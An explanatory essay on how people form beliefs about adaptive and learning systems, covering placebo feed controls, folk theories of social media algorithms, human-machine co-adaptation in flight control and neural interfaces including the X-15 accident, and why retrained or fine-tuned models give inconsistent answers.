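Social media users often can't tell whether a setting works, because they never see the feed they would otherwise have had. *The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 paper by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, examined this in an interview study and an online experiment. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. One control was a "popularity" slider, which in its placebo version randomised the posts. When the feed did not do what they expected, users often blamed themselves, like the Nest owner who thought the failed learning was probably his fault.

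A later study found a much smaller effect on satisfaction. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the experiment with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no slider, a working slider or a slider that shuffled the posts. In the original experiment, the placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users browsing their own feeds also found little difference.

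Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the gap. The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider gave people something new to read. Their own feed scrolled continuously, and the slider added less. If they are right, part of the original "placebo" effect was a real benefit.

The researchers also tested what caused the small remaining effect. A button that only swapped the first two threads did not noticeably raise satisfaction, so the pleasure of clicking was probably not the cause. A shuffled feed without a slider did not noticeably raise it either. The people who seemed slightly more satisfied had used a slider, working or not, and felt more in control as a result. This fits the idea that they expected the slider to improve the feed, although the researchers avoided asking about expectations because asking might have changed those expectations.

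*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also gives reason for caution about illusions of control in general. Across its 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to succeed. People may need a plausible explanation of how a control works before they believe it has much effect.

### Folk theories of the feed

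Outside the laboratory, no researcher tells users what a technical system does, so they develop their own informal explanations, called folk theories. A folk theory is a kind of mental model, usually pieced together from experience and hearsay.

Some people have no theory of the feed's algorithm because they don't know there is one. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied how Facebook users reasoned about the News Feed, whose algorithm chose which posts they saw. The participant quoted in the title had assumed that a friend was missing from the feed because the two weren't close. This is the opposite of the E-meter error, since the user overlooked an algorithm that was there.

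The follow-up by Eslami and colleagues, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), drew on interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of the algorithm's output. The interviews revealed ten folk theories, some unexpected. Some participants used an interface with "seams", or visible hints about what the automation was doing. The sample was diverse but not random, so it can show which theories exist but not how common each one is.

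A folk theory can be wrong and still fit everything a user has seen. Many Instagram users believed that the people at the top of their story viewer lists were secretly checking their profiles. According to The Next Web, Instagram adapted the order to the user's own behaviour rather than the viewers', so a crush appeared near the top because the user kept looking at the crush's account.

Other theories are good enough to act on, by Norman's standard. Suppose somebody ends each post with a question because they believe that posts that start a conversation spread further than posts that only collect likes. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Facebook's 2018 scoring system gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text and 30 for a significant comment. This person would have been right about which posts spread further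 without knowing any of the numbers, or that further multipliers applied.

### How a superstition keeps itself going

People can form a false theory from luck alone. In superstitious learning, a good result happens to follow an action, so the person repeats the action and never finds out what would have happened without it.

Imagine a video app whose recommendations are good on 70% of evenings, at random. After a bad evening, one user closes and reopens the app three times, which has no effect. The next evening is good 70% of the time, as it would have been anyway. From the user's point of view, the trick has rescued seven bad evenings out of ten. The number they need is

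effect = P(good | action) − P(good | no action),

where each term is the chance of a good evening after a bad one, with or without the trick. The user knows that the first term is about 0.7. They have no estimate of the second because they use the trick after every bad evening. It is also 0.7, so the effect is zero. Since people tend to try remedies when things are unusually bad, some improvement will often follow whatever they do.

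The E-meter's users show how easily people excuse failures, so even three failures in ten may not raise doubts. Believing that a system learns makes its failures even easier to excuse. If a calculator gave two answers to the same sum, its owner would know that something was wrong, but a user who believes an app learns can attribute a different answer to something it has learned since yesterday.

People can believe a useless system is helping them if they rarely see it fail. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* describes an experiment in which 27 people turned over cards to win or lose points. They believed that an AI-controlled brain-computer interface was using sounds to help them track the losing cards. The device did nothing, but the researchers had rigged the game so that losing cards almost never came up. Most participants thought the device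 had helped, and this belief led them to take greater risks, which would lose them points in a fair game.

Superstitions can also make people avoid things. *The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, points out that people tend not to go back to an option that once turned out badly, so they get no further feedback on it. An unfairly low opinion therefore tends to last, even if chance caused it. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and gets one poor answer may type out the figures by hand for months afterward.

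### Telling a false theory from an unproved one

A user can test whether an action works by sometimes leaving it out. The video app's user could toss a coin after each bad evening, use the trick only on heads, and write down what happened next. If the trick raised the chance of a good evening from 70% to 90%, the user would need about 60 bad evenings with it and 60 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At most three in ten evenings would be bad, so the test would take more than a year, and a user with a correct theory could easily give up before finishing.

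If the system really learns, comparing evenings with and without the trick is a less reliable test, because the effect of earlier use may last into the evenings without it. The Nest owner who thought that pressing the thermostat had taught it not to use Auto-Away would have had the same problem.

Looking for a case where two theories predict different things is often quicker. An E-meter user could have pasted in the same paragraph several times. A fixed algorithm would have given the same reading each time, while the random meter's readings would have varied. Both explanations of the Instagram list predict that the crush will be near the top while the user keeps visiting their profile. If the user stops for a few weeks, the explanation based on the user's own behaviour predicts that the crush will move down the list, but the secret-admirer theory gives no reason to expect this.

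Researchers can also run a placebo control, as Kosch and colleagues recommend, by giving one group the adaptive system and another group a sham with the same description. If both groups report equally good adaptation, the reports are no evidence that the real system adapts well. A single user can't run this test, and some questions need information from inside the company that runs the system. Facebook users who guessed that comments counted for more than likes were right, but they couldn't have worked out from their own feeds that a significant comment counted for 30 times as much as a like.

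## What happens when the user and the system adapt to each other at the same time?

A user can test a theory about the system by sometimes leaving an action out, but this works best if the system stays the same during the test. In co-adaptation, the user and the system each change in response to the other, so each alters the evidence that the other learns from. As a result, two learners that do well separately can fail together, and the user may draw the wrong lesson from the failure.

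### A cursor with two learners

Imagine a cursor that should land 10 centimetres to the right of its starting point. Its landing place is the sum of two contributions, one from the user and one from a system meant to help. Each keeps its contribution from one attempt to the next, and changes it only in proportion to the last error, which is 10 minus the landing place. The user corrects by a fraction *a* of the error and the system by a fraction *b*. If the error on one attempt is *e*, the error on the next is

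*e* − *a* × *e* − *b* × *e* = (1 − *a* − *b*) × *e*.

Suppose *a* is 1.1, so the user overcorrects slightly. With the system switched off, each error is −0.1 times the one before, and the errors run 10, −1, 0.1. A system with *b* = 1.1 would do equally well without the user. When both make corrections, each error is −1.2 times the one before, so the errors grow.

| Attempt | User's contribution | System's contribution | Cursor lands at | Error |
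|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 22 | −12 |
| 3 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −4.4 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 13.64 | 13.64 | 27.28 | −17.28 |

The errors shrink only if the factor is between −1 and 1, so *a* + *b* must be between 0 and 2. The user cannot check this without knowing *b*. But co-adaptation isn't harmful in itself. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, either learner alone would halve the error at each attempt, while both together remove it in one attempt.

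In the bad case, the user adds 11 cm between the first two attempts, and the cursor moves 22 cm. The user then takes away 13.2 cm, and the cursor moves back 26.4 cm. Each centimetre the user adds moves the cursor by one centimetre, and the system supplies the rest, but to the user the cursor seems twice as sensitive as it should be. More attempts won't correct this belief, because the ratio of the cursor's movement to the user's change is 1 + *b*/*a* every time.

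The false belief has some benefit, because a user who holds it will halve their corrections. That makes *a* 0.55 and the factor −0.65, so the errors start to shrink. But the ratio is now 3, so the cursor seems to have become even more sensitive. If the user responds by cutting *a* to a third of its original value, the ratio rises to 4. Smaller corrections thus make the cursor appear more sensitive. To discover the real cause, the user would have to make no correction for one attempt and see that the cursor still moves.

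People are less regular than this. They get tired, change how strongly they correct, and stop when something looks odd. They also react late, which generally makes oscillation more likely.

### Pilots who fly with adaptive controllers

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem while trying to keep planes flyable after damage. An adaptive flight controller uses measurements of the plane's behavior to change how the control surfaces respond. On NASA's NF-15B test aircraft, for example, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues worked with a neural network that altered the flight controls' gains. A gain is the strength of a response, such as how far the tail surfaces move for a given error.

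Pilots also have gains, which set how strongly they move the controls. *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations* describes a model in which the pilot compares current tracking performance with a memory of normal performance. If the difference is large enough, the pilot changes these gains in proportion to the size of the unusual errors. The researchers tested the model on data from ten people whose simulated vehicle suddenly began to handle differently. If the model is roughly right, a damaged plane with an adaptive controller has two learners, the pilot and the controller, reacting to the same errors, as with the cursor.

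*Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior*, by the NASA researchers Anna Trujillo and Irene Gregory, describes the pilot and the software as "two adaptive controllers interacting". In an experiment, the researchers made control surfaces fail and varied how long the controller took to adapt. Longer adaptation times led to larger errors in pitch (nose up or down) and roll, and to more stick movement. Both were also greater while the controller was adapting than at other times. Altitude and course drifted during the failure and slowly returned to their earlier values.

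Trujillo and Gregory concluded that the controller should adapt as fast as possible. This seems to contradict the cursor example, in which a stronger correction by the system makes the errors grow. The two can be reconciled if the controller finishes adapting before the pilot has had time to adapt. If a pilot spends half a minute learning to fly a damaged plane, what they learned becomes wrong as soon as the controller restores normal handling. If the controller restores it within a few seconds, the pilot has less to unlearn. But a fast controller only helps if it is stable while the pilot is moving the stick, which is a separate engineering problem.

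In a second experiment, *Adaptive Controller Adaptation Time and Available Control Authority Effects on Piloting*, Trujillo and Gregory (2013) found that a controller that adapted in three seconds was fast enough to help pilots keep their errors down. Pilots' workload fell with the adaptive controller, and they rated the plane as easier to control, most of all when the controller adapted in three seconds.

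The same experiment tested displays that showed how much of the safe flight envelope (the range of manoeuvres the plane could safely make) a manoeuvre was using, as a percentage. With the displays, altitude errors increased, mental demand rose and the plane seemed slightly harder to control, even though damage changes how much control is left and the pilot can't feel the limit directly. Adaptation time mattered more than the displays did. Trujillo and Gregory suggest that better awareness of the aircraft may outweigh these drawbacks. That is possible, but the drawbacks are what they measured. The displays showed how much control remained, not what the controller had learned or whether it had finished, so the experiment doesn't show whether displaying that information would help.

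*Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* takes a different approach, giving the pilot feedback through the stick. NASA flight tests had shown that pilots could fall into oscillations with adaptive controllers, with each correction feeding the next. The proposed remedy adjusts how strongly the pilot's commands reach the controller and pushes back on the stick, so the pilot can feel when this is happening without having to look at anything. It also adds a third adapting component to a loop that already included the pilot and the controller.

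Knowing exactly when a pilot has started to fly differently would be useful. *Piloting Changes to Changing Aircraft Dynamics* (Trujillo and Gregory) describes an experiment in which people tracked a moving signal while the simulated aircraft's damping, frequency, gain and time delay differed from run to run, to find which of these changes most affect a pilot's responses. A later paper by Trujillo and Gregory, *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation*, presents two methods for predicting stick movements and detecting changes in the pilot's behaviour, to help decide when automation should take over. Such a takeover would raise a further difficulty for the pilot, because flying in an unfamiliar way to cope with a fault could itself look like incapacity.

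### How the X-15's controller adapted

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened long before these experiments. The X-15 was a rocket plane that dropped from a B-52 bomber, climbed almost out of the atmosphere and glided back. Its tail surfaces turned it powerfully in dense air but did almost nothing at the top of the climb, where small rockets had to turn it. No fixed control gain suited both conditions, so one of the three X-15s carried an adaptive control system called the MH-96.

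The MH-96 kept the gain close to the highest value the plane could tolerate. It raised the gain until the plane's controls began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation grew too large. In their reconstruction of the system, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove these changes as

*y* = |*G* δ| − *k*.

Here δ is the controller's output, *G* is a filter that passes only oscillations at about half a cycle per second, and *k* is the largest oscillation allowed. The gain went down when *y* was positive and up otherwise.

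But things other than instability could also affect this signal. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements often reduced the gain below its best value. On one flight, electrical noise made the automatic rocket control so poor that the pilot switched to manual control. During development, a sharp stick movement at high altitude could lower the gain so far that the automatic rocket control briefly disengaged. The engineers added a filter to reduce the effect of such movements.

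Large or rapid commands could have the opposite effect. They saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillations that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose too far and the controls became unstable. On two flights, the plane briefly could not be controlled in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the tail. One began with what NASA called "a rather modest pitch control command" and some simultaneous roll. These incidents are clearer examples of a pilot and a controller interfering with each other than the fatal flight is. When the pilot moved the stick to manoeuvre, the movement also changed how the plane would respond to the next one.

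Pilots usually couldn't tell that the gain was off its best value, and in most conditions this didn't matter. They rated the adaptive X-15 about as highly as the other two, and more highly in thin air, where its stronger damping made re-entry easier. The system also hid changes that pilots were used to feeling. Lowering the landing gear normally pitches a plane slightly, which confirms that the gear has moved, but the MH-96 cancelled this motion. Pilots appreciated the automatic correction but were somewhat uncomfortable about losing the cue.

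The pilots of the adaptive X-15 adapted to it in turn. On landing, the stick felt unnatural because they had to push it forward where an ordinary plane would have needed a pull. Some trimmed the nose down beforehand so that they would have something to pull against. The 1971 report attributes most of the unusual handling to the fact that the stick commanded a rate of rotation, rather than to the system's changing gain. The pilots had adapted mainly to a fixed rule, which they could learn because it stayed the same from one landing to the next.

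### Flight 3-65

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the adaptive X-15 up for its 65th flight. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experiment in the wing pod began to arc one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet. The arcing, in which electricity jumps across a gap, disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. The equipment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and engineers had assumed it would be safe higher up (NASA, 2015).

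Adams reported warning lights for a computer and his instruments. He then switched his main attitude instrument, which normally showed the plane's orientation, to a precision mode needed for an experiment. While he rocked the wings as planned, the plane banked too far and began a slow drift to the right. Half a minute later, he reported losing the pitch and roll dampers, the part of the system that suppressed unwanted motion.

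Near the top of the climb, Adams took direct control of the rockets with a separate stick on his left. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did this, but evidence collected by Barshi and colleagues indicates that he forgot. He also moved the left stick as if the attitude instrument were in its normal mode, when it was still in precision mode, which looks like mode confusion. According to Discover magazine, Adams had trained on a simulator that had only the normal mode.

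Sources differ on how clearly the cockpit showed the mode. Barshi and colleagues show a labelled cockpit photograph with an indicator light for the precision mode next to its switch, although Discover suggests that a better design might have had a light. NASA describes the fault more narrowly than Discover does, as "a lack of mode indication on a critical flight instrument". A light elsewhere on the panel may have been of little use to a pilot concentrating on that instrument.

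The ground staff didn't help Adams notice. Their data had become erratic when the arcing began, one controller had seen a disagreement with the radar, and another had reported that Adams was having a control problem. Even so, the flight controller told him several times that he was "real good". Fourteen seconds after the last reassurance, Adams said the plane felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds after that he said he was in a spin. NASA says the ground staff had kept quiet about anomalies because they assumed the pilot understood the situation better than they did.

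Adams came out of the spin, but the plane was upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces from one end of their travel to the other as fast as they could move. The plane started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

### Did the adaptive controller cause the accident?

NASA's page about the crash states that the MH-96 "caused the airplane to break up during reentry", which concerns the plane's last seconds. The accident board's two main recommendations dealt with how the plane got into trouble in the first place. They were to give the control room a display of the plane's heading and to screen pilots for a tendency to vertigo. Much of the later disagreement comes from treating how the trouble began and what broke up the plane as one question.

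In 2008, Dydek and colleagues used simulations to examine how the X-15 would have flown with a modern adaptive controller. They first simulated the plane with a reconstructed MH-96 and, 80 seconds into the flight, removed 80% of the right tail surface's effectiveness to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees to the right, went into a spin and dived, while the adaptive gain oscillated. They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that had a mathematical proof of stability and allowed for the limits on how far the surfaces could move. With the same failure, the simulated plane stayed under control and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky developed the comparison in a 2010 journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*.

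The simulation shows that a failure of one tail surface could have defeated the MH-96, but it is weaker evidence about what did happen. Dydek and colleagues believed that no flight recordings were available and worked from the radio transcript, whereas Barshi and colleagues present recorded telemetry, including the MH-96's gains. The real disturbance was electrical noise that stopped a few seconds before Adams reported the spin. The simulated plane never recovered from its spin, but the real one did, and its final oscillation began only after that recovery.

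The simulated pilot is the bigger problem for studying the interaction. It was a simple fixed controller that corrected errors in speed and altitude. It could not misread an instrument, forget to disengage the MH-96 or learn a new way of flying. The 2008 paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with a modern controller. This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because the paper tested only one failure, with a simulated pilot that could not be confused.

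NASA reopened the case partly to settle such questions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reviews the aircraft's systems together with the people involved, and describes the accident as the only one in aerospace in which a crew was lost on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) analyses the flight using reconstructed data and a simulation of the MH-96, and emphasises how electrical and instrument failures affected Adams's decisions. According to Barshi and colleagues, the arcing started the accident, Adams very likely couldn't recognise his control problems, and the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the ground had aborted it.

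This account moves most of the blame away from the MH-96, but the contributing factors still include its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and a design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. Barshi and colleagues also think the final oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had disengaged the system.

It is harder to say whether adaptation caused that oscillation, because the plane had other features that encouraged it. According to NASA's 1971 report, engineers had added a filter to stop the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency, but the filter introduced a delay that produced limit cycles. The engineers had to compromise by lowering the whole range of gains. The tail surfaces also had a maximum speed, and they controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in one could remove control of the other. A non-adaptive controller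 with the same filter, surfaces and high gain could have oscillated too. But the rule for adapting pushed the gain towards the edge of stability, so it seems fair to call it a partial cause.

The flight is therefore a better example of a user losing track of several hidden states at once than of two learners driving each other into instability. There is little sign that Adams and the MH-96 were adapting to each other in the final seconds. Some of the hidden states, like the display mode, had a name and a switch, but others, like the gain, had no label or noticeable feel.

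NASA later limited the role of adaptation. The controller for its Space Launch System rocket is based on fixed gains, with an adaptive part that strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its course and weakens the response when it detects unwanted oscillation. NASA reports that an F/A-18 jet flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories in 2013 to test the controller.

### Decoders that learn from the body

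Some users can't avoid co-adaptation, because they can only control their device through a signal that both they and the system have to learn. A brain-computer interface uses a decoder to turn brain activity into commands, for instance to move a cursor. A muscle-signal interface does the same with the electrical activity of muscles, measured by electromyography (EMG), and can control a prosthetic hand. Users have to learn which activity produces which movement, and the decoder has to adapt to each new user because it won't fit them perfectly at first.

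In early experiments the decoder stayed fixed and the user did all the learning, which worked. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under some mild assumptions, co-adaptive learning, where the decoder learns too, can do better than a fixed decoder. The cursor example shows that it can also do worse.

The order in which the user and the system learn makes a large difference. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (2023) describes co-adaptation as usually alternating, with the decoder updated after the user has practised for a while. In the cursor example, taking turns removes the instability. If the user corrects first and the system corrects what is left, a full round multiplies the error by (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*), which is 0.01 when *a* and *b* are both 1.1. In practice the turns overlap, because a person can't stop learning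 while the decoder is being updated.

The 2023 paper proposes that the user and the decoder learn at the same time, towards a shared goal. The training encourages the user to produce brain signals that are easier to tell apart, while the decoder learns to separate them. A shared goal removes conflicts between their aims, but it doesn't by itself guarantee stability, since the cursor's user and system also had exactly the same goal.

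Decoders often learn from examples labeled with the intended movement. *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders* (2012) and *First Contact* (2022) explore ways to adapt without these labels. This would spare users repeated calibration sessions, but it would also make using the device harder to distinguish from training it. A user trying a new way of tensing a muscle might also be training the decoder.

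### Learning rates, and who adapted to whom

Researchers sometimes model co-adaptation as a game, in which the user and the decoder are players and each tries to reduce a cost of its own. A one-dimensional version shows why the decoder's learning rate matters. Suppose the user wants a movement of size 1. The user produces a signal of strength *E*, the decoder multiplies it by *D*, and the error is 1 − *DE*. After each attempt, both take a step that reduces the squared error:

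change in *E* = η₁ × *D* × (1 − *DE*)

change in *D* = η₂ × *E* × (1 − *DE*)

The learning rates η₁ and η₂ set the size of the steps. When the movement is nearly right, each attempt multiplies the error by about

1 − η₁*D*² − η₂*E*².

This factor has the same form as the cursor's 1 − *a* − *b*, but the effective corrections now depend on what the two sides have learned. Suppose both learning rates are 0.4. If *E* and *D* are both 1, the factor is 0.2 and small errors soon disappear. If the signal is weaker, with *E* at 0.4, and the decoder multiplies it by a *D* of 2.5, the movement is still correct, but the factor is about −1.56 and small errors grow. The user would not be able to tell these two situations apart while the movement is correct.

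Designers can discourage the second situation by penalising large values of *D*, a technique called regularisation. The user then has to supply a stronger signal, so a choice about the decoder can change how they use their muscles.

Madduri and colleagues combined a game-theoretic model with an experiment in which participants used muscle signals while the decoder adapted. According to Waggoner's (2026) summary in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, the decoder's learning rate and regularisation influenced both performance and users' observed behaviour. This suggests that engineers could steer what users learn by adjusting the decoder.

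Waggoner calls the study a very important contribution but questions one reading of it. The method recovers how the user and the decoder behave together, but in general it does not identify a single explanation of how the user adapts. In the cursor example, someone who saw only the errors could work out that *a* + *b* is 2.2, but not whether the user's share was 1.1 or 0.7. Researchers know the decoder's rule and can allow for it, but even then different explanations of the user's behavior may fit the data. A person whose muscle signals change after a decoder update may have learned something lasting, or may be applying an old habit to a new situation. One way to find out would be to bring back the earlier decoder without warning and see whether the earlier signals return at once.

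Simulated users avoid this problem because researchers know how they learn. *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements With an EMG-Based Closed-Loop* (2026) trained a decoder to recognise finger movements from simulated muscle signals, with 91% average accuracy per finger. A virtual user then learned by trial and error to control a hand through the decoder. The researchers repeated the learning five times under three conditions.

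| Virtual user | Steps to reach 95% of best performance | Best performance |
|---|---|---|
| Had already learned the movements without the decoder's feedback | 162.2 million | 97.33% |
| Started afresh | 259.5 million | 94.64% |
| Started afresh and could observe the decoder's output | 194.6 million | 97.82% |

Among the virtual users that started from scratch, observing the decoder's output cut the learning time by a quarter and raised the best performance by about three percentage points. The user with earlier training still learned fastest. The output is only one visible sign of the decoder's state, but it showed the virtual user how the decoder had interpreted each signal, which might not be clear from the movement of the hand alone. Human users may gain less from such a display because, unlike virtual users, they have to divide their attention to use it. In Trujillo and Gregory's experiment,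 the additional displays made flying more mentally demanding.

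## How does unstable learning make a system hard to predict?

Learning instability can make a system hard to predict even if its users never adapt to it. It is the tendency of a learning process to reach different or fluctuating behaviour after small changes in the data, their order or the starting point. If a company trains a model twice on the same examples, the two versions will usually do about equally well but answer some questions differently. Someone who knows what to expect from one version may be wrong about the other.

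### Why training has more than one result

Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program runs the model on a small batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors, and moves on to the next batch, often in random order. A large model has so many parameters that a vast number of combinations fit the examples about equally well, and nothing in this procedure forces training to end at a particular one. The random choices come from a starting number called the seed, so changing the seed is often enough to produce a different model.

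Suppose a lender's model scores applicants as *a* × income + *b* × savings, and every past applicant had savings equal to their income. Only the sum *a* + *b* then affects how well the model fits the data. A model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives every past applicant the same score as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the lender cannot tell from the data which is better. But if a new applicant has an income of 10 and no savings, the first model gives a score of 10 and the second a score of 0.

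*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. A related term, predictive multiplicity, means that several models with nearly equal accuracy disagree on individual cases. Some researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film about witnesses with conflicting stories. The lender's process is underspecified, but its two models show no multiplicity on past applicants, because they disagree only about people unlike those in the data.

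### How much can two equally good models disagree?

Imagine that two models each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 900 right. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they agree on everything. If they have no mistakes in common, exactly one of them is wrong on each of 200 questions, so they disagree on all 200. With *k* mistakes in common, the number of disagreements is

200 − 2*k*.

The accuracy is 90% whatever *k* is, so it doesn't show how often the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that independently trained models disagree roughly as often as each is wrong. Here, that would mean 100 disagreements and 50 shared mistakes. If each question were about a different patient, the answers for 100 patients would depend on which of two equally accurate models the hospital used.

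Retraining might never reveal the 50 shared mistakes, because both models give the same wrong answer in each case. Agreement between models makes an answer more likely to be right but doesn't prove it.

### Fifty copies of an image classifier

D'Amour and colleagues made the problem widely known with experiments on models that are now old. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and changed only the random seed. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, a common test set of photographs, but pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of the images on average.

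The researchers then tested the copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in less familiar settings. The copies disagreed on 51% of its images. Some of this increase came from the choice of objects, because the copies already disagreed on about 25% of the ordinary images in the same categories. The unfamiliar settings therefore roughly doubled the disagreement. On heavily pixelated photographs, accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between copies as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

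The researchers found similar differences in 100 versions of the language model BERT that rated how alike two sentences were. All the versions matched human ratings about equally well, but this accuracy was a poor guide to which versions relied on gender. To test for that, the researchers checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was about 0.7 in one version and only 0.3 in another.

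Another experiment tested models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in their random seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly at different points in patients' stays.

The copies had different faults, which suggests that the training data left room for several ways of solving the task. If the data had simply been misleading, all the copies would probably have had the same fault. D'Amour and colleagues think they underestimated the range of solutions, because in most experiments they varied only the seed.

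### Fine-tuned language models

Developers often adapt a trained language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. With few examples and many parameters, fine-tuning can produce many different models that fit the examples about equally well, which is called multiplicity.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned a language model with five different seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, all five copies scored about 85%, yet two copies typically disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, they disagreed on about 32%. The COPA result is less clear evidence that equally accurate copies can disagree, because the copies' accuracy varied widely, so some of the disagreement came from copies that had learned the task badly.

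Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, controlled for accuracy by comparing only models that scored similarly. They fine-tuned 40 copies of a language model on records, such as credit applications, that they had turned into sentences. On average, with 512 training examples from a German credit dataset, a copy was right 72% of the time and two copies disagreed on 7% of the applicants. For 23% of the applicants, at least two of the 40 copies gave conflicting answers. Across all the datasets, disagreement ranged from 2% to 11% for pairs and from 6% to 29% for the whole group.

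The figure for the whole group is higher because it counts a disagreement even if only one copy out of 40 differs from the rest. That figure is useful to an applicant who wants to know whether an equally good model might have given a different decision. The figure for pairs is more useful to someone whose bank replaces its model once.

A model's confidence does not reliably show which answers would survive retraining. Hamman and colleagues therefore propose a measure of stability that requires only one model:

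stability = average of *f*(*x*ᵢ) − average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)|.

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's confidence in its answer for case *x*, and the *x*ᵢ are slightly altered versions of that case. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for the original case, but 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5 for four altered versions. The average is 0.7 and the average difference is 0.2, so the stability is only 0.5.

On a dataset about income, this measure tracked the real disagreement between copies much better than confidence did, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.62. On the German credit data, it did slightly worse than confidence. The researchers also applied it to a large set of hospital records and classed 20% of the predictions as confident but unstable. They did not retrain 40 copies on those records, which would have taken more than five days, so the 20% is an estimate, not a count of answers that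 changed.

Developers can also combine several models and pass doubtful cases to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, found that this left far fewer wrong predictions unchecked than relying on a single model, while moderately increasing the number of cases for experts to review. However, all the models can be wrong together, and two small groups of models can still disagree with each other.

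### Churn between versions

Companies usually encounter multiplicity when they replace a model. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that industry calls this churn. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), define churn as the share of cases on which two models' predictions differ.

They give the example of replacing a model that is 90% accurate with one that is 91% accurate. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes one more in every hundred, so the churn is 1%. At worst, it fixes all of the old model's mistakes (10% of cases) and makes new ones on another 9%, so the churn is 19% for the same one-point gain in accuracy. High churn also makes it harder for developers to tell whether the new model is better. They would need to check about ten of the changed answers in the best case and almost 1,000 in the worst.

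Cormier and colleagues tried to reduce churn by training the new model partly on the old one's predictions. If the old model was right about an example, they blended its output with the correct answer to make a new training target. If it was wrong, they kept the correct answer but gave it a weaker value. This reduced churn by between 14% and 46% in all nine combinations of dataset and learning method they tested. Accuracy barely changed, and the largest loss was 0.4 percentage points.

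The remaining churn may still cause problems for people who rely on particular answers. Cormier and colleagues wrote that unnecessary changes can disorient users, but they measured only the models and did not test whether people noticed the changes or made worse decisions because of them.

### Three reasons for a different answer

A person who asks a chatbot the same question on Monday and Tuesday may get two different answers and conclude that it has learned something. It may have, but two other possible explanations involve no learning.

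Random sampling can make a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Suppose a chatbot answers a hard question correctly 70% of the time. If someone asks twice with the same parameters, context and settings, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) that one answer is right and the other wrong. Half of those pairs would look like an improvement and half like a decline.

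The other is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the 4s to 1,230 one at a time, it rounds back to 1,230 each time. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 1,230 + 8, which it rounds to 1,240.

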